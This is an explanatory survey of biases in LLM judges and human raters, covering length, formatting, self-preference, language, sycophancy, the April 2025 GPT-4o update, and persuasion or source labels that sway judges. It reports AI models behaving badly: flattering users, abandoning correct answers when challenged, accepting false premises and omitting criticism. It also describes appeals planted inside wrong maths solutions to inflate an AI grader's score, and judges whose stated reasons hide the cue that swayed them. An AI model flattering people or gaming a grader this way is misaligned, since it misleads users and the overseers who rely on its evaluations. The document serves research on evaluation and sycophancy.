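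Extra length is less appealing when it is plainly irrelevant. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) gave models a choice between normal passages and passages of more than 300 words. Every passage contained the true answer to a question, usually in a small part of the text. The models preferred the long passage in 40% to 55.5% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

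### Why two measures of length disagree

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in their 21 judges. On unedited MT-Bench answers, the correlation between the verdict and how much longer answer A was than answer B ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They suggest that verbosity is much less of a practical concern than in 2023, though they limit this to their own prompt and measure.

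This study also included two of the judges that strongly preferred expanded answers, Llama 3.3 70B (correlation of 0.0011) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.0025).

Both results could be right, because a correlation over unedited answers reflects both the judge's bias and the quality of the answers. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, but the judge picks the longer one in 10 of those 60 because of its length. If the judge also correctly picks the longer answer in the other 40 pairs, the longer answer wins 50 times, and length seems to make no difference even though it decided 10 verdicts. Conversely, if the longer answer is better in 70 pairs, a perfect judge picks it 70 times and looks biased toward length.

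A controlled edit removes this problem, but it also makes the two answers almost equally good. As with order, a slight preference matters most when the answers are this close, so an effect of +0.44 on padded copies doesn't mean that length decides 44% of ordinary comparisons.

However, the correlations that Norman and colleagues report are suspiciously small. Even if length had no effect on the verdict, chance would typically move a correlation over 2,391 comparisons about 0.02 from zero. All 21 values are closer to zero than that, and 17 are below 0.005. The 21 results are not independent, because the judges saw the same answers, but one would still expect more scatter.

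Swapping the answers is one possible cause. Suppose the verdict is recorded by slot, but the length difference keeps its original sign when the answers change places. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would then have a positive correlation in one order and an equally large negative one in the other, and the two would cancel out. The study's definition is unclear about how the researchers handled this, so for now the figures are weak evidence that length has stopped mattering.

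### Formatting and surface polish

Markdown is a simple way to add headings, bullet points and bold type to plain text. Four of the five judges in Soumik's study strongly preferred a Markdown version to plain prose with the same content. To see whether people share this preference, two annotators, one of them Soumik, compared the same 30 pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of those pairs. The annotators agreed with each other on barely half the pairs, and 57% of 60 choices is consistent with no preference. The gap between the judges and the annotators suggests that the judges overvalue formatting, but two people are too few to show what readers in general prefer.

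Judges of computer code have a similar weakness. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed features such as variable names and the claims made in comments, in five programming languages, without changing what the code does. These changes led every judge they tested to score some programs too high and others too low. Asking the judge to write test cases before scoring did not solve the problem.

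*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 AI judges that score answers to questions about images. In one condition, the researchers deleted the question and replaced the image with a black one, so the judges had nothing to check the answer against. They measured how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall. With reasoning switched on, the fall was 0.988 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.917 for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 0.200 for GPT-5.1. On a scale from 1 to 10, a fall of 0.200 takes a score of 9 down to 7.4.

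GPT-5.1 may have guessed the question from the answer or treated the missing input as a technical fault. Either way, it gave high scores to answers it could not check.

### Familiar text and self-preference

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a whole text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

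T is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each one. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Text that is familiar to the model has low perplexity.

Perplexity may help to explain *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) suggested a cause that doesn't require recognition. A model writes by choosing tokens that it finds probable, so its own answers tend to have low perplexity for it. If judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, they will favour their own answers. If perplexity rather than recognition is the cause, a judge should also favour another model's answer that it finds equally probable.

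Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may in fact be better. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher win rate. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion about self-preference.

Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) found a much larger effect in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They collected word definitions from five English dictionaries and four LLMs, then had the same LLMs judge them in 8,000 pairwise comparisons with the sources hidden. The largest self-preference was 73.3 percentage points. Length is an unlikely cause, since the LLMs' definitions were shorter than the dictionaries'.

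A good answer should do well with every judge, so other judges' ratings are a useful comparison. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Elo rating that each judge gave its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the difference ranged from +90% for GLM-4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to −38% for GPT-4o. The size of these percentages is hard to interpret because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, but their direction is more informative. A preference for probable text should make every judge favour its own answers, so it can't be the whole explanation if GPT-4o underrates itself. However, even the direction is uncertain because the other judges may share a bias.

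### Familiar languages

Comparing languages is another way to test the perplexity account. Models are trained on far more English than Yoruba, so they should assign a lower probability to an answer in Yoruba. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. The judge chose between a correct and an incorrect option, one in English and the other in another language, with instructions to ignore the language.

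The researchers measured each judge's preference for English by taking its accuracy when the correct option was in English and subtracting its accuracy when the correct option was in the other language. A judge with no language preference should score roughly zero. Most judges favoured the English option when the question was in English. Results varied more when the question was in the other language. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for many languages, mostly favoured the language of the question.

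Zhou and colleagues compared judges' preferences with the difference in perplexity between the two options. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so judges tended to prefer the less surprising option. But perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in their preferences (the square of the correlation).

They then fitted two regressions. The first predicted the preference from perplexity alone:

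y = α₀ + α₁ · Δppl

Here y is how strongly the judge prefers the first option, and Δppl is the difference in log perplexity. The second regression added a separate constant for each language pair. These constants improved the prediction a lot for Yoruba but only a little for Chinese. They would not have improved it if language mattered only through perplexity.

Familiarity, as measured by perplexity, therefore explains only part of the language bias. Its true share may be somewhat larger than the regression estimate, because perplexity also depends on how an option is phrased. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to match the phrasing to each judge's own style, but some noise remained. This noise makes the effect of perplexity look weaker, so the regression attributes more of the bias to the language constants.

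### Controlling for length and style on leaderboards

A leaderboard has thousands of comparisons between unedited answers, but no padded copies of those answers. Its operators can still use a regression to estimate the effect of length and subtract it, much as the order term in the previous section removes the advantage of an answer's position.

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In 2024, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version. It models the probability p that the judge prefers the answer of model m to the answer of baseline b on instruction x:

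log(p / (1 − p)) = (θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ · tanh((Lₘ − L_b) / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

- θₘ − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models, as the judge sees it.
- The middle term is the effect of length. Lₘ and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so each additional word counts for less once the gap is large. φₘ is the strength of the effect.
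- The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. γₓ describes the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ and ψ_b describe how much each model's performance depends on it.

After fitting the statistical model, you set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds to a probability for each instruction, and average the probabilities. The result estimates how often the language model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A language model compared with itself gets 50%, as it should.

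Suppose φₘ is 0.5 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.762, length adds 0.381 to the log-odds. If the predicted chance of winning was 60%, the log-odds were 0.405. Removing the length term leaves 0.024, or a 50.6% chance, so length accounted for almost all of the lead.

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, applies the same idea to human votes under the name *style control*. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model that produces its ranking:

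log(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

The four x values describe how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each β is the effect of one of these features on the votes and is the same for all models. The ranking then uses only the scores s.

Neither regression distinguishes padding from real detail. In the truncated pairs above, the judges rightly preferred the complete answer. A regression over many such pairs would attribute that preference to length and remove it, penalising models for being thorough. Similarly, if LMArena voters like headings because they make an answer easier to use, style control removes credit the model deserves.

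Neither regression has a term for confidence or accuracy. If longer answers also tend to sound more confident, the length term absorbs some of the effect of confidence, and the rest stays in the quality score. Similarly, if longer answers tend to be more accurate, a model that writes long, accurate answers may lose some credit for its accuracy.

The regression also needs each model's answers to vary in length. If a model always wrote 200 words more than the baseline, a high θ with a weak length effect would fit its results just as well as a low θ with a strong one. In practice length varies, but not at random, because models write more on some kinds of question than on others. The instruction term in AlpacaEval's model helps with this only as far as a single difficulty value captures those differences between questions.

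Like randomising the order, the correction works only on averages, so a judge that selects single answers or rewards a policy still favours longer answers.

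## Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

*Sycophancy* means shaping an answer to please someone or agree with them rather than to be correct. The same answer can flatter one person and contradict another, whereas its length is the same for every reader. If human raters reward sycophancy, a model can earn their approval by repeating what they already think.

### Four kinds of sycophantic answer

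Most early tests of sycophancy had a user state a view and then ask a multiple-choice question. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the first full study of sycophancy on open-ended tasks, using five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

An assistant may agree with the user's opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they weren't sure of it, accuracy fell by up to 27%. An assistant may also change its answer when the user challenges it. When researchers replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%.

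An assistant may also give undeserved praise to the user or to something the user likes. Claude 2 called an argument about the colour of the sun "a strong scientific argument" when the user claimed to like it, but found "a flawed premise" in it when the user claimed to dislike it. Finally, an assistant may accept a false premise. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants often repeated the wrong name, even though each could identify the real poet.

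### When is agreement a fault?

Agreeing with a user who is right is fine, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only *inappropriate agreement*, which means validating a claim that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Identifying it requires judging separately whether the claim is valid, which is easy when the claim is about a date but much harder when it is about a moral question.

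Changing an answer after an objection can also be rational, because the objection is evidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right falls to 44%, so switching makes sense if there is one clear alternative.

In the test by Sharma and colleagues, every answer got an objection, so the objections carried no information, but the models couldn't know that. Even so, rational updating poorly explains what Claude 1.3 did. Its stated confidence averaged 90.6% in its first answers and 85.3% in its second ones, which were usually different. If those figures are taken at face value, such a reversal is rational only if users are more than 50 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. Stated confidence is a crude measure, so this is only a rough check.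 According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), Atwell and colleagues compared models with a Bayesian standard in 2026 and argued that rational updating does not fully explain sycophancy.

An answer can also be sycophantic because of what it leaves out. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first commented on each post as a story about an unnamed narrator, then replied to the same text as a message from the user. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it dropped that judgment from its reply to the user between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the time. Shifts in the other direction were much rarer.

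Part of this gap may be harmless, because only the first prompt asked for an evaluation. But a rater normally sees just the reply to the user, so they can't know that the model gave a harsher verdict under another prompt.

### What 15,000 comparisons rewarded

To find out whether raters reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

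P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ is the same function as in reward-model training. The researchers started by assuming that every weight was close to zero, so a feature got a large weight only if the data supported it.

The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out sample, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points, so an answer with even the strongest feature would win only about 56% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Being truthful also made an answer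 more likely to be preferred.

The crowdworkers therefore did prefer answers that agreed with the user, but only slightly. The regression can't show whether this preference was a mistake, because the agreeing answer may have been better whenever the user was right.

### Agreement with valid and invalid claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these cases in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by its visitors, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An LLM graded each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in this table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

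| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. The HH-RLHF results fit that conclusion reasonably well. The Chatbot Arena results fit it less well, because the gap there was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The difference in topic may partly explain this, since people may want support more in a quarrel than on a geography question.

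Rewarding agreement can cause problems even when the user is right. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, answers that agree with them will tend to get higher ratings. A reward model may then learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

### Agreement that convinces

Raters may also choose a sycophantic answer because it persuades them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them and asked for comment. Crowdworkers chose between a truthful answer that explained the error and a sycophantic answer that defended it. Each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually convincing.

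The crowdworkers usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were not the users who held the misconception, and they couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably reflect how convincing the wrong answers were (covered in the section on plausible reasoning) more than a wish to hear agreement.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 picked the sycophantic answer in 45% of the hardest cases. When the truthful answer corrected the user without giving details, the reward model picked the sycophantic one 95% of the time, so much of that preference may be for detail rather than agreement.

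### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI gave the details in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

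The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and it believes the changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small increase in the weight given to the thumbs data can make training favour flattering answers over candid ones. Suppose the older signals score a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs data make up 20% of the reward, the candid answer leads by 0.06 points. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.01 points.

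OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on users' preferences, so it shared the weakness of the new reward.

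The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Neither account includes a test in which only the thumbs signal changes, so how much it contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain. OpenAI also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of its users makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found that, without any retraining, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average.

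### Why a thumbs-up differs from an annotator's verdict

A paid annotator typically compares two answers while following written instructions. A user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer, often about their own life or work, and can't compare it with a more candid one. Users also choose when to click, so their feedback probably over-represents strong reactions. But they know better than any annotator what they wanted, and OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

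Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that users and independent annotators may also differ because people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. A user who states a misconception usually holds it, whereas an annotator may not. Suppose 20% of annotators share the misconception of a group of users. They and the users choose the agreeing answer over a correction 80% of the time, and the other annotators do so 25% of the time. The annotators as a group then choose agreement only 36% of the time. Training would therefore reward correction if it used the annotators' choices, but agreement if it used the users' choices.

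Shapira and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, because visitors there judge answers to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### How preference training can amplify agreement

Shapira and colleagues also work out when training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with it before training. In an idealised form of RLHF, which balances reward against distance from the starting model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. The share of agreeing answers becomes

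p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is its average over the correcting ones. Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, every correcting answer has a reward of 0, and β is 1. A model that agreed 20% of the time will then agree 40% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time, and one that agreed 90% of the time will agree 96% of the time. The same reward has little effect on a model that almost never or almost always agrees with the false belief.

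The difference in reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. With weak optimisation, agreement rises only if the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer is positive, so a simple majority is not enough. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, and agreement falls.

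For each test prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, increased agreement on these prompts and reduced it on the others.

So preference training can either increase or reduce sycophancy. The reward was higher for correction on most of these prompts, but a model that had gone through RLHF was more sycophantic than it had been before. Sharma and colleagues also had mixed results. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced two kinds in another model.

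### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues tested the claim that preference training is the main cause. They used three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The *base* model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example conversations, and preference training comes next.

The researchers used three existing tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged. The Perez test measures how often a model agrees with a user's opinions, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and measures, for example, how often a model validates the user's feelings or accepts the user's framing. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

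| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
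| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On personal advice, by far the largest increase came before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3's biggest increase on opinions came in the final stage, which rewards answers that can be checked automatically.

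The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with agreement, and measured how strongly the training data produced it. In all three models, the four datasets that produced it most strongly were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets. But in the preference data, the preferred answers produced it more strongly than the rejected ones, so these data still slightly favoured agreement.

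The study has two important limits. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the SFT examples, so human preferences may have entered through those examples. The three models also learned preferences from fixed pairs of answers, not by reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to RLHF.

The two papers' findings are compatible. Yang and colleagues show that a model can be very sycophantic before preference training begins, and Shapira and colleagues show when that training makes it worse. Tülu 3 already agreed with 85% of users' opinions after supervised fine-tuning, which left little room for an increase. Human preferences are therefore unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy, but a reward that favours agreement can still add to it, as probably happened in the GPT-4o update.

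### What users like and what they notice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026) that users rated sycophantic advice more highly and trusted it more. The advice also made them less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI, so high ratings from users are weak evidence that advice is good for them.

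However, Shapira and colleagues cite four papers to support the view that people find an assistant less trustworthy if it rarely challenges their mistakes. Both findings could be right if people enjoy agreement in a single conversation but lose trust once they notice that the assistant agrees with everything. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this, since users seemed to like the update in the small test, but after the release enough people objected for OpenAI to thank them for speaking up. A rating of one answer can't capture this loss of trust, because the pattern only shows over many answers.

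## Can flattery, authority or pressure sway an LLM judge?

An LLM judge seldom has a stated opinion, so an answer has less chance to flatter it by agreeing than it would with a user. But a judge can still face social cues and pressure that don't make an answer any better. Its prompt can include a claim that most people prefer one of the answers, praise for the judge's expertise, or a note that an expert wrote the text. Someone can also object to its verdict and ask for a new one.

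### Inserting a cue and judging again

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, an automated set of tests for 12 biases in LLM judges. A judge first compares two answers, one of which counts as better. The tester then adds a cue, such as a fake citation in the worse answer, and has the judge compare them again. The *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same. A judge that ignores the cue and never changes its verdict by chance has a rate of 1.

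In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of these tests on seven LLM judges. One test added a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people prefer the worse answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 12% of its verdicts in this test, for a robustness rate of 88%. But it also changed about 9% when given the original prompt again, so the claim added about 3 percentage points. The robustness rate alone therefore overstates the claim's effect about fourfold.

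The next table shows, in percentage points, how much each cue changed the share of verdicts for the answer it was attached to. The claimed majority always backed the worse answer. The citations were invented, and the tones were cheerful, sad, angry or fearful.

| Judge | Claimed majority | Citation in the worse answer | Citation in the better answer | Emotional tone in the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
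| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +17 | +12 | +6 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −13 | −14 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +1 | −36 | −32 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +8 | −19 | −36 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +7 | −14 | −39 | −60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +9 | −22 | −38 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +5 | −22 | −36 | −68 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, followed the majority and trusted the invented citations. The five judges from 2026 (the last five rows) hardly followed the majority, with an excess of 1 to 6 verdicts in 100, too small for any to count as biased under the study's rule. They also marked answers down for the invented citations, perhaps rightly, whereas CALM describes judges as trusting them.

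Emotional tone had the largest effect, though lost clarity may explain part of it. Using the same tones in the worse answer changed almost nothing, since that answer was already losing.

A model that resists a claimed majority can become less resistant when developers adapt it. The claim changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, but 26 in 100 for Perplexity Decider and 27 in 100 for Clef, two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B. This may be partly because the two models don't write an explanation, but their training and the form of the request also differ.

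### Persuasion inside a wrong solution

CALM puts the claimed majority next to the answers, in a part of the prompt that the writer of an answer normally can't edit. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, put an appeal inside the answer. They took up to 100 questions from each of six maths benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, which human annotators checked. Fourteen LLM judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an appeal.

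The researchers used seven kinds of appeal. They give detailed results for four judges (Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), which makes 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each appeal.

| Appeal | What it does | Combinations in which the score rose | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that the solution fits the judge's past verdicts | 22 | +3.2% |
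| Reciprocity | Stresses the writer's effort and hopes for a fair return | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | Ties approval to the judge's role or values | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert has approved the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | Admits weaknesses and mentions hardship | 7 | −1.0% |

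Hwang and colleagues report larger averages, such as +1.41% for the majority appeal, because they average only the combinations in which the score rose. Across all 24 combinations, flattery had very little effect and two of the appeals lowered scores on average, so the gains from the other appeals are unlikely to come merely from adding a sentence.

The researchers conclude that every judge is vulnerable, but GPT-4o's scores rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, and fell by 0.7% on average. It scored solutions 4.5% lower when they claimed majority support, but about 1.7% higher when they appealed to consistency and about 1.6% higher when they appealed to reciprocity.

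The largest rise in the table of results was modest. An appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19 points, or 8.0%. The scores without any appeal are more worrying. The four judges' scores for these wrong solutions averaged between 2.6 and 4.4 points out of 5, though some partial credit may be fair.

Two appeals together raised scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, consistency alone raised scores by an average of 2.4% and identity alone by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%. This was the most effective of the 21 pairs, so chance may have inflated its effect. However, the joint effect also exceeded the sum in all ten of the top pairs that the researchers report.

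Appeals also swayed Qwen 2.5 14B when it compared two solutions to each of 100 questions. Solution A won 36% of the verdicts without an appeal and 42% with an appeal to consistency. Solution B's share barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%, while ties fell from 23% to 17.5%. The appeal seems mainly to have turned ties into wins for Solution A, much as a slight preference for one position decides a close comparison.

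Larger judges were not reliably harder to sway. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more combinations than the 8B version did, and GPT-4o did so in more than GPT-4o mini. All 14 judges date from April 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show how current models respond.

Warning the judge in the prompt to ignore persuasion helped only partly. In a test of Qwen 2.5 14B on one benchmark, the warning weakened the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the score inflation worse, because the persuasive language often appeared in its reasoning.

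### Labels that name a source

A label can influence a judge even if it contains no argument. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Each text came with a sentence stating either what kind of author wrote it or what year it was written. People wrote all the texts, so many of the labels were false.

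In one run, the first text in every pair got one label and the second got the other. The next run swapped the labels. For the ELI5 explanations, GPT-4o chose the first text 72% of the time when it was labeled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, but 42% of the time with the dates reversed. Position bias can't explain this 30-point difference, because the texts stayed in the same order.

| Labels that changed places | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
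|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 1950 | +30 | +16 | +16 | +4 |
| Human and unknown source | +7 | +3 | +14 | +6 |
| Human and LLM | +4 | +6 | +16 | +22 |
| LLM and unknown source | +4 | +5 | +4 | +5 |

A positive number means the judge favoured the label named first. Marioriyad and colleagues also tried an "expert" label on ELI5 with GPT-4o, and it gained 18 points against an unknown source. They conclude that the judges rank experts above other people, people above LLMs, and LLMs above unknown sources. With only 100 pairs, differences of 3 to 7 points are weak evidence on their own, but all twelve comparisons of human, LLM and unknown sources are in the same direction.

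A judge might reasonably give some weight to these labels. An explanation from 1950 may be out of date, which would fit the finding that dates affected explanations more than stories. But 30 points is a large effect for a date, especially when the judge can read the whole text and should need such hints less.

Labels also matter when they tell a judge that the work is its own. In ordinary tests of self-preference, a judge might recognise its own style or find its own text familiar. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style from the test by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored these sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, the judges' apparent preference for their own sets largely disappeared after the researchers allowed for the quality of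 the sets and the strictness of each judge.

The researchers then matched each judge's own sets with sets by other models that it had scored about equally. They told the judge, sometimes falsely, that it had chosen a set itself or that another language model had. Labeling a set as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with labeling it as another model's. Who had actually chosen the set changed the score by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

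All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the score for "own" and lowered it for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised it for "own", GPT-5.5 only lowered it for "other", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered it for both.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on a more realistic task, scoring research proposals from 1 to 10, and found a smaller effect. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The effect could still matter when a model grades a draft that the prompt describes as its own. Leaving out that description removes the cue and has no downside.

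### Reasons that don't mention the cue

A judge's written reasons rarely reveal these biases. Marioriyad and colleagues had both judges give a short reason with every verdict, then counted how many reasons named the label. Their results section reports that none did, although their abstract says only that mentions are rare. The judges instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also finds that reasons mention date and source labels at rates near zero, and warns that audits based on written reasons would miss much of the bias.

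The prompt partly explains this result. Its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity and to give the choice before the reason, so the reason could only justify a choice the judge had already written.

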